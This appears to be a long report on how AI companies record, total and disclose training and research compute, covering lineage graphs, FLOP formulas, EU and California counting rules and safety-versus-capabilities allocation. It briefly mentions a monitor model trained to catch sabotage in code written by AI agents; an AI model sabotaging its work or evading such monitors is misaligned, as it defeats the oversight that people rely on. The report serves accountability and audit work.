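OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system the company is testing to look for misuse across a customer's related requests. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives the alert's type and severity but none of the customer's text, unless the customer chooses to share it. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting.

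A company can still count the compute if it discards a conversation but keeps the model's name, the token count and the time. These are enough for the server calculation above, and the company needs them for billing anyway. Inworld's *Data & regions*, the documentation of a smaller AI vendor, lists this kind of usage data as exempt from zero data retention.

Lifland worries that a company could have its publicly available models do AI research and then use the results internally. If those requests came through an account with zero data retention, the registry would list them as serving customers, and an auditor would have no transcript to check what they were for. The auditor could still ask who owned and paid for the account.

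Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped. That is a good reason to let customers keep their text private, but a much weaker reason to let a company's own staff do so. Dean and Larsen's table nevertheless allows the same exception for internal inference. A company could reasonably limit the internal exception to work that involves a customer's protected data.

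A missing transcript also does not show whether the company trained on the request. Mistral's *Zero data retention* explains that retention and training are separate controls, so a customer can opt out of training while Mistral still keeps the text. The registry therefore needs separate entries for retention and training.

### Common faults and their signs

Most errors in these records come from ordinary habits, and many leave signs that a company can look for every month.

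| Fault | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts | One user runs jobs around the clock for unrelated projects | Individual logins; a separate identifier for each agent session |
| Vague project names | A large share of hours under "test", "misc" or a team's name | A fixed list of project codes, each with an owner |
| Jobs outside the scheduler | Telemetry shows busy chips with no matching job | Block direct access to the machines; log approved exceptions |
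| Interactive sessions | A long job with no stored script and short bursts of activity | Time limits; a log of the programs run in each session |
| Restarts counted twice | Overlapping entries for the same chips, or a total above capacity | One entry for each run of a job, with steps left out |

Interactive sessions, in which a researcher reserves chips and types commands directly, are a normal way to debug code. One session can include work for several projects, but the scheduler log shows a single job. Short sessions hardly affect the totals. A session that holds hundreds of chips for a week deserves an explanation, which the researcher can usually give if asked that month.

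Jobs run outside the scheduler are a more serious problem because they leave no entry to correct. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to log in to a machine directly, such as testing a repair. But telemetry will reveal this work only if telemetry was on at the time, and the people who can bypass the scheduler may also be able to switch it off.

Some chip-hours will remain unexplained after all these checks. The company should list them as unassigned and report how many there are. If it spread them across the known projects in proportion to each project's size, every chip-hour would appear to belong to a project, and nobody would see how much work the company had failed to trace.

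## Tracing a model's lineage and adding up its training compute

A scheduler log does not show which model a job produced, so a company that wants to know how much compute went into a model also has to record the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models, datasets and jobs behind it. Adding up the compute is easy once the lineage is complete, but deciding which jobs should count is harder, and regulators and researchers disagree about it.

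### Lineage as a graph

A model's lineage is like a family tree in which a model can have any number of parents. It is a graph in which each node is a saved model or a dataset, and each link is a job that used some nodes to make another.

The example below comes from the invented company that runs Clusters A and B. The company's model has 100 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Synthetic text is text that a model wrote. A fine-tune is a shorter round of training on top of an existing model.

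| Job | Started from | Produced | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data generation | An earlier model | 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining | The synthetic text and 9 trillion other tokens | The base model | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | The base model | The released model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Later fine-tune | The released model | An updated model | 1 × 10²⁴ |

Researchers often copy and rename files, so a file name is a poor way to identify a node. A fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, works better. Identical copies have the same fingerprint under any name, and changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. The software that launches a job should record the fingerprint of every model and dataset the job reads, and of everything it saves.

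Even trivial jobs need a recorded link between their inputs and outputs. If an engineer compresses a model to run on fewer chips, the compressed copy has a new fingerprint, and without a record of the compression it would look like a model with no parents. Filtering a dataset creates the same problem.

To find a model's total training compute, the company follows the links back from the finished model, lists every job along the way and adds up their compute. Each job should be counted only once, which matters when a company merges models. Suppose it fine-tunes the base model separately for law and for medicine, using 10²⁴ FLOP each time, and then averages the two sets of parameters into one model. The base model took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute for its synthetic text, so the merged model took 9 × 10²⁴ in total. Adding the totals for the two fine-tuned models would give 16 × 10²⁴,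 because that would count the base model twice.

The graph also shows which models share a base. That would help with a national register like the one McKernon and colleagues proposed, because it would let developers group related models into families and maintain entries for only the most capable ones.

Jobs whose results were never used stay in the graph as dead ends. When a machine fails, for instance, any work done since the last saved copy is lost and produces no node. A company might also train for a week, find that the model is getting worse, and go back to an earlier copy, which leaves a longer dead end. Whether such work belongs in the total depends on the counting rule, but nobody can apply the rule if the company has deleted the record.

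For some parents, the company won't fully know how much compute was used. It may have trained an old model before it had a registry, or bought synthetic text from another developer without learning how much compute it took to generate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would accept an estimate based on context and the market price of compute, as long as the company documents it. The registry should include these figures and mark them as estimates, since a blank would count as zero in the total.

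### Two ways to measure a run

A company can calculate a run's compute from the model and its data. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So for a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the invented pretraining run, that is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

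The company can also start from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose the run used 10,000 of Cluster A's H100s for 17.5 days. That is 4.2 million H100-hours, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40% utilisation, the total is again 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation for a run on Cluster B would use the peak speed of that cluster's chips.

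The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company to use either the chip method or the token method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends reporting both. The chip method covers everything that ran, including unusual training techniques, and reveals less about the model's design. But it cannot separate the work of two programs that share a chip. The token method can attribute compute to each technique. The company can also use it before training starts, when it knows the planned size of the model and dataset but not how well the chips will perform.

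### Why the two methods disagree

For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest using the geometric mean of the two. This is sensible for a regulator who has only those numbers, but a company has the underlying records and should find out why the results differ.

Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong. The European Commission's formula uses the term "GPU utilisation", but the figure that monitoring tools report under that name does not measure how close a chip comes to its peak speed, as explained earlier. If the invented company used a monitoring figure of 97% instead of the correct 40%, its pretraining run would appear to have used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times the real amount.

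Utilisation can also make the two methods agree when they shouldn't. Engineers often calculate it by dividing 6 × parameters × tokens by what the chips could have done at peak speed. Putting that number into the chip formula just gives 6 × parameters × tokens again, so the two methods match even if that figure is wrong. An independent check needs readings from the chips' own counters, such as the tensor activity described in the previous section.

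Those counters would include recomputation, which the token formula leaves out. Training needs the intermediate results from the model's first pass over the data, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard them and calculate them again. Doing this for the whole model adds about two operations per parameter per token, which would bring the invented run to 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission lets companies exclude recomputation. Casper and colleagues want companies to count the operations the hardware actually performed, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving recomputation out. Excluding it makes more sense for a figure meant to indicate a model's capabilities, because the repeated work saves memory but doesn't add to what the model learns.

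An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so a company needs to use the 8-bit peak for an 8-bit run. Using the 16-bit peak with the same utilisation would roughly halve the total. If a chip handled several formats at once and the company cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, which may overstate the compute but is unlikely to understate it.

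For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the token formula should count only the active parameters. If the invented model had 500 billion parameters but used 100 billion for each token, the correct figure would still be 6 × 10²⁴. Using all 500 billion would give 3 × 10²⁵. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it applies only to dense models, in which every parameter is active.

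Other differences are usually minor. The token formula ignores the extra work of relating each token to the others in a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a more detailed calculation. Restarts also make little difference. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered utilisation by only 1% in Llama 3's training.

### Adding up the stages

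After pretraining, the invented company uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes six. The model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on half of those tokens takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a stage total of 2.5 × 10²⁴. A company that applied the token formula only to the training tokens would report 1.5 × 10²⁴.

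In some systems, nearly all the training compute goes into generating attempts rather than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in training and 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

The synthetic text came from an earlier model, also with 100 billion parameters. It generated 5 trillion tokens, of which the company kept the best 1 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 5 trillion took 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip method needs a separate utilisation figure here, because chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training. If utilisation was only 10%, the job took about 2.8 million H100-hours. Applying pretraining's 40% to those hours would give 4 × 10²⁴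 FLOP, four times the true amount.

The released model's total is therefore:

6 × 10²⁴ + 2.5 × 10²⁴ + 1 × 10²⁴ = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below 10²⁵, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and imposes extra duties. Some months later, the company fine-tunes the model with another 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵. The European Commission treats a provider's own later work as part of the same model, so the fine-tuning compute is added to the earlier total. It also expects companies to estimate the total before pretraining and track it throughout the model's life.

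If any one of the four jobs were missing from the record, the model would appear to be below the line:

| Missing job | Apparent total | How the link might get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data generation | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | The data team saved the text without noting which job wrote it |
| Pretraining | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | The company started its registry after it trained the base model |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 10²⁴ | The job ran on another cluster under a different project |
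| Later fine-tune | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | A product team ran it and filed it as routine maintenance |

A company can look for these gaps by listing every saved model or dataset that has no parent, and every large job that has no output. Some will have a good explanation, such as a downloaded dataset or an experiment that failed.

An estimate could leave out a job and still fall within the 30% margin. For example, an estimate of 8.1 × 10²⁴ would be acceptable for a true total of 1.05 × 10²⁵, because adding 30% to it gives about 1.05 × 10²⁵. The European Commission allows the margin because companies may have to estimate before training is complete. A company with full records of a finished run should rarely need a margin that wide.

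Small jobs can also matter because they improve a model's performance. The research institute Ai2 trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer answers that a grader had rated as more useful. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's training compute, yet the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They would let companies skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the compute, unless a regulator asks for it. That could be a reasonable limit on paperwork for regulators, but it is a poor rule for the registry because the omitted compute can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The invented company's synthetic text is only about 10% of its total, but leaving it out moves the updated model from above 10²⁵ FLOP to below it.

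### Three rules for what counts

In its guidelines, the European Commission sets out the broad principle that companies should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, then lists exceptions. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Office will base its enforcement on them, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

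*California SB 53* (2025) requires a model's training compute total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law's threshold is 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

Casper and colleagues propose principles for future standards rather than interpreting any particular law. They want companies to count all the compute they used to develop a model, including data preparation, testing and abandoned attempts. They worry that developers will move compute into activities that a narrower rule doesn't count.

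#### Synthetic data

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including text that is later discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the company trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the company needed them to find the ten. In the invented example, counting only the trillion tokens that the company kept would reduce the data job's compute from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The updated model's total would then be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold.

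Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a company could reuse to train other models. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, and that a developer who makes data in-house should not look worse than one who buys it. They acknowledge that the EU AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The fairness problem is real, but a company could solve it by adding an estimate of the compute used to generate the data it buys. If nobody counted this compute, developers could lower their totals by shifting compute from training to generating better training data.

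A company could exploit the exception for public data by publishing its synthetic text and then training on it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest counting any that the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the model.

California's definition does not mention synthetic data. The law requires the total to "include" training and later modifications, so it is unclear whether a company must add anything else.

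#### Failed runs

The European Commission excludes compute that helped only by teaching people something, such as exploratory research or a failed data-generation experiment. It does not mention discarded branches of a main training run, but the same reasoning seems to exclude them. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum explicitly exclude discarded branches. Casper and colleagues count them, and California's definition does not address them.

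Suppose the invented company's pretraining went wrong after 8 trillion tokens, and the company restarted from a copy saved at 6 trillion. The lost work took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that compute counts, the released model's total is 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold before any fine-tuning.

Counting a run like this seems wrong if the total is supposed to indicate capability, because another company could train an identical model without the mishap and report a lower figure. But some abandoned work improves the final model. If a company trains five candidates and releases the best, the other four made that choice possible, just as the 90 rejected samples did in the synthetic data example. The European Commission has a clear rule for rejected samples but not for rejected candidates. The most consistent approach would be to count candidates that the company trained to choose among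 and leave out work that it lost.

#### A teacher shared by several students

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, but includes the compute used to run the teacher to generate private training data.

Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training toward a model's total compute. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 had learned partly from DeepSeek's R1 model, and the $6 million did not cover R1's training. They argue that such narrow accounting makes a capable model look misleadingly cheap.

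They do not explain how to divide a teacher's compute among several students. Suppose the earlier model that wrote the invented company's synthetic text took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two other models also learned from it. If all three students count the teacher in full, their combined totals include 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training that used only 4 × 10²⁴. Dividing the teacher's compute equally would avoid this, and each student would count about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the company later trained a fourth student, the totals for the other three would fall even though those models had not changed. It is better to show the teacher's full compute on a separate line for each student, with a warning not to add the students' totals together.

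Teachers can have teachers of their own. If each generation of models writes training data for the next, a rule that counts every ancestor would make totals grow with each generation, even if the company used no more compute for each new model than for the last. Any rule that includes teachers therefore needs a stopping point, such as counting only the models a company trained or used specifically for the current project.

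#### The same model under each rule

The table applies the rules to the released model, before its later fine-tune, and includes the lost pretraining work and the teacher. The California column assumes that only the activities named in the law count.

| | European Commission | State of California | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
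| Synthetic data | 1 × 10²⁴ | Not mentioned | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Lost pretraining work | Apparently excluded | Not mentioned | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | Excluded | Not mentioned | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | At least 14.7 × 10²⁴ |

The last total is a minimum because Casper and colleagues would also add smaller experiments, recomputation and some testing. They would exempt work whose only effect is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the company can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because they are often hard to distinguish from work that makes a model more capable.

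Merging can produce even larger disagreements. Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one sparse model. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest model, which gives 10²⁵. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

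If a registry records each job's compute and what the job did, the company can calculate a total under any of these rules, so the registry does not have to settle the disputes between them. For the main published figure, the Commission's rule is the most practical of the three. It covers more than California's, and a company can apply it without deciding how much of its general research belongs to each model. But the company should publish the other items alongside that figure, much like the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose, so that a reader who thinks the teacher model's compute should count could add it.

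### The one-third rule for modified models

The European Commission uses a different test when another company modifies a model. As a rough guide, that company becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

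For an original model below the 10²⁵ line, the comparison counts only compute that directly contributed to adjusting its parameters. This excludes the compute used to generate the invented model's synthetic text, so the original figure is at most 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the one-third limit is at most about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A fine-tune of 10²⁴ FLOP by an outside company would be well below that limit, but the same fine-tune took the model past 10²⁵ when the original developer ran it.

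But if the outside company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the limit becomes a third of a fixed threshold. For models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³ and the limit about 3.3 × 10²². The fine-tune of the invented model would use about 30 times the lower limit. The outside company would then take on a provider's duties because the developer had not shared its training compute.

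## Sorting compute by purpose

Even after a company adds up the compute behind each of its models, much of its chip time remains unexplained. Abandoned experiments, customers' requests and checks for misuse may not appear in any model's total. To account for them, the company has to divide all its compute by purpose, and this breakdown is called its compute allocation.

Anthropic tracks how it allocates compute to see where effort is going and how that changes over time (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is fair for compute hours, but a job's purpose is harder to verify because somebody has to judge it, and two honest people can disagree.

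### From logged jobs to shares

The company starts by choosing categories that cover every chip-hour and don't overlap. A basic set would be serving customers, checking requests for misuse, capabilities research (to make models able to do more), safety research (to make them less dangerous) and idle time.

Next, each job gets a label for its purpose. The first guess comes from the project code, so a job from the coding project would start as capabilities research. This takes little effort and is usually right, but it can mislabel a job because the code identifies the team rather than the work. For example, a safety team might train a large model to study it, and a product team might later release that model. The final label should depend on what the job did and where its output went.

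Dean and Larsen would use both AI and people to classify jobs. A model could give each job a provisional label based on its code, datasets and launch command, while people check the largest jobs and any flagged as uncertain. Where a few jobs use most of the chip time, as in the Shanghai logs described earlier, people could cover most of that time by reviewing a small fraction of the entries. The company can check a sample of the remaining labels.

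When a job's purpose is unclear, two reviewers can label it separately, and a third can decide if they disagree. The third reviewer should write down the reason, so that the next similar job gets the same label. None of them should know the running total. If the company has promised to use 10% of its research compute for safety and the total stands at 9.8%, a reviewer who knows this will be more inclined to count the next job as safety.

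Labels can also go out of date. Suppose a safety team generates a million examples of honest answers for an experiment, and a month later the pretraining team adds them to its general training data. The job that generated the examples now has a second purpose. A company with a good lineage record can find such cases by looking for safety jobs among the ancestors of its released models. It should correct the label, keep the old one on file and recalculate the earlier month's figures.

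The last step is to add up the H100-equivalent hours in each category and divide each sum by a total. The choice of total can change the published shares as much as the labels do.

### An example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company:

| Category | Share of all compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | Requests through apps and other software |
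| Customer use later trained on | 2% | Requests that feed into training, directly or after paraphrasing |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Models that check for misuse |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | All research that does not qualify for the next category |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use |

The six shares add up to 100%, so customers used 21% in all. A summary of the same example puts capabilities R&D at 66%, which apparently includes the 2% of customer use that the company trained on. In a companion example, where the company is slowing its research, capabilities R&D takes 20% and customers get 51%. If companies published their allocations, outsiders could see this kind of shift.

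Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models to help with any of these. The compute used by an agent that writes code for a capabilities researcher therefore counts toward the 64%. They admit that they have no precise definition and that many edge cases remain. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company cannot greatly advance its capabilities with compute from another category.

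The 4% for non-capabilities R&D does not exactly measure safety research. When a company runs a model for its own use, Dean and Larsen call the compute "safety" if the use has no significant effect on capabilities. Taken literally, this definition would include the compute used when the company's lawyers ask a chatbot to summarise contracts. A company that wants to report its safety research should put ordinary office use in a separate category.

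The company could also truthfully report the same 4% in several ways. It is about 6% of R&D compute, since R&D took 68% of the total, and 4.3% of the compute that was not idle. If the company counts its safeguard classifiers as safety work, the share of all compute rises to 8%.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

The 6% safety share that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026 describes actual allocation from 13 to 20 July. The company released it with measurements of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents.

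The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of all its compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the figure excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic therefore described the estimate as conservative.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, about 12%, measures. According to IT之家, it is the share of compute that went to safety when Anthropic counted only AI research done by AI, which leaves the total amount of AI-driven research unknown. EconoTimes reported instead that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all the company's research compute, which leaves the share of that research spent on safety unknown. IT之家's account of the method is more detailed, which slightly favours its reading, but Anthropic's own page is the better source for the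 definition.

Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research work in August is based on tasks, not chip time, so it should not be confused with either version. IT之家 reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. A company could label compute jobs in much the same way, though it would want people to check the grades.

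One week is a short period over which to measure an allocation. If a large training run the following week increased a company's research compute by half, safety's share would fall from 6% to 4% even if safety researchers kept the same amount of compute. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would make such swings visible. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow frontier development. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also regards the measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies will require common methods and independent verification.

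A company can also put serious effort into safety while spending only a small share of its compute on it. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out. Ten people studying how a model reaches its answers might use only a few machines, while one pretraining run takes up a whole cluster for months.

Half a year before Anthropic's disclosure, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommended that companies track how they distribute compute. This is one of at least 14 metrics the paper proposes for following the automation of AI research, and one of those it describes as relatively straightforward for a company to collect. It also suggests that companies could report this metric confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could start estimating the distribution from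 public sources.

However, Chan and colleagues mainly recommend other measurements for finding out whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research. Companies could test how well AI performs each kind of research, or ask staff how much it speeds up their work. This is sensible, because either kind of research could pull ahead even if the share stayed at 6%.

### Dollars and chip-hours

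Anthropic gave investors a different allocation of its compute costs when it filed for a public share offering in October 2026. Downing reported that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers. Serving customers therefore cost less than about $3 billion.

For 2025, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training models, $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales, so those costs were 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch treated all of them as compute for running models. By these figures, serving customers made up about 40% of the compute bill. That share seems to have fallen since, but the two estimates use different evidence, and the 2025 one relied on projections made near the end of the year.

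Combining the filing with the July disclosure does not give a reliable estimate of safety's share of Anthropic's total compute. Multiplying research's share of compute (two-thirds) by safety's share of research (6%) gives 4%, but one figure measures dollars over six months and the other measures compute over a week, and the price of an hour of compute varies a great deal.

In the third quarter, about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went on the short-term compute mentioned earlier, which cost more than the rest, according to the investor research site Sacra. Anthropic said this was the main reason its margin fell. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a loss in the third. If an hour of the short-term compute cost twice as much as an hour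 of the rest, it would account for half the bill but only a third of the hours. If Anthropic then used all of it for a single purpose, such as research or serving customers, that purpose's share of spending would be much larger than its share of chip time.

A company can avoid this effect by charging every job the same average price, whichever chips it ran on. That brings the dollar shares closer to the hour shares, but it hides that one group's urgent demand made compute more expensive for everyone. Accountants also have to allocate the cost of idle chips, while a registry can list the hours as idle. A bill for "compute and infrastructure" may also cover things that have no chip-hours. A company that publishes both dollar and hour shares should explain its pricing rule alongside them.

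#### What a financial audit tests

Auditors of a US company's annual accounts test whether the accounts follow accounting rules and are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to mislead an investor. For compute, they would typically compare the recorded costs with invoices and contracts and check that each cost falls in the right year. They would also want the company to use a reasonable and consistent method for dividing shared costs between serving customers and research.

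Auditors have good reason to look closely at how a company divides its costs between research and serving customers. Moving the cost of serving customers into research makes each sale look more profitable. But a company that has promised to limit its capabilities research is tempted to do the opposite and label research as serving customers. An auditor checking for inflated margins may not look for that.

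Financial auditors also give no opinion on whether research was for safety or capabilities, because both count as R&D expense. They do not normally test how many chip-hours each project used, unless the company relied on those hours to allocate a cost. Half-year and quarterly figures get even less scrutiny, because US rules require an audit only of the annual accounts in a share offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

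The filing is still stronger evidence than a blog post in one respect, because securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Dean and Larsen want similar liability to apply to compute allocations.

### Three doubtful jobs

The boundary between safety and capabilities research causes more trouble than any other. Take the invented company with Clusters A and B, which together provide 16.8 million H100-equivalent hours in a week. Suppose research used 10 million of these, of which 500,000 were plainly for safety. Three more jobs are doubtful:

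- A test of whether a new model can break into computer systems used 100,000 hours. The safety team ran it to decide which safeguards the model needs, and kept the results to itself.
- A job that trained a model to find mistakes and sabotage in code written by agents used 300,000 hours. The company wants the model as a monitor, but it could also grade coding attempts during reinforcement learning.
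- A job that trained the main model to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions more closely used 600,000 hours. The safety team proposed it after a series of incidents, and it also made the model a better assistant.

A narrow rule counts a job as safety research only if the job does little or nothing for capabilities, while a main-purpose rule counts any job run mainly for safety.

| Job | Hours | Narrow rule | Main-purpose rule |
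|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly safety research | 500,000 | Safety | Safety |
| Hacking test | 100,000 | Safety | Safety |
| Code monitor | 300,000 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Refusals and instructions | 600,000 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Safety total | | 600,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Share of research compute | | 6% | 15% |

The share more than doubles even though the company ran the same jobs. The narrow rule would also exclude the hacking test if the safety team passed the results to colleagues who used them to improve the model's programming ability, and the share would then drop to 5%.

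The company could split each mixed job instead. Counting half of the last two as safety would produce a share of 10.5%, but the half is not based on any measurement. If staff chose 30% or 70%, an auditor would have trouble showing they were wrong.

The narrow rule is better for a headline figure because it doesn't count doubtful hours as safety work. A company that wants to look careful has a reason to overstate its safety work, and so does one that has agreed to limit capabilities research. As with outside compute, Dean and Larsen worry that companies can mislabel hours without meaning to deceive anyone. A manager whose project might lose its chips will tend to notice its safety benefits.

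But under this rule, the code monitor would add nothing to the company's safety share, even though it might prevent more harm than anything in the first row. If a law set a minimum share on this basis, companies would have a reason to prefer safety research that never improves a product. A fairer disclosure would report 6% for safety alone, 9% for work that serves both purposes and 85% for capabilities. Readers could then apply whichever rule they preferred.

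### Requiring publication instead

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a proposal that may avoid much of this argument. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish that research. The group doubts that a regulator could directly separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more than the regulator about their own work and most research probably mixes the two.

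A company would gain less from labelling capabilities research as safety if it had to publish the work, because it would pay for all the chips and then share the results with its competitors. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published it, without deciding what kind of research it was. In the example above, the company could publish the code and results of its instruction training and count the job as safety, or keep them private and count it as capabilities. Its choice would give some idea of how much it valued the capabilities.

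Publication can make safety research less useful, because researchers often learn most by working on the company's newest models with its real code, and the company won't allow that if everything they touch becomes public. AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress was still disclosed.

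An auditor still has to recognise capabilities progress to decide what a company may withhold, but only in the disputed passages rather than across every research job. Some safety findings, such as a new way around a safeguard, would also be dangerous to publish in full. The group acknowledges much of the uncertainty and would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, which would be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. The minimum could rise to 25% once the arrangement was working.

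Publication would not stop safety work from improving capabilities, either. AI Futures Project models a company that uses 70% of its compute for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective compute for capabilities. The group considers one alternative competitive with its own proposal. Under that alternative, auditors would check that private safety compute goes to safety and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights. Companies could keep their safety work secret, but auditors would have to make the judgment that publication is meant to make unnecessary.

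In a voluntary disclosure, publishing safety research works best as a supplement to the labels. A company can publish as much of this research as is safe and report how many of the compute hours it labeled as safety went into the published work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known promise of compute for safety shows that the size of such a promise can depend heavily on what the percentage is measured against. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

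People often shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is a much larger promise. The original wording refers to a stock of compute fixed in July 2023, and it is unclear how the four years affect the amount. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips when it made the promise, and 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 in the following three years. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the promise | Chips for the team | Total over four years |
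|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips, for all four years | 20,000 throughout | 80,000 chip-years |
| 20% of one year's use of the original chips, spread over four years | 5,000 on average | 20,000 chip-years |
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20,000, rising to 160,000 | 300,000 chip-years |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. Even on the first reading, which is probably the most natural, the team's share of the company's chips would fall from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received.

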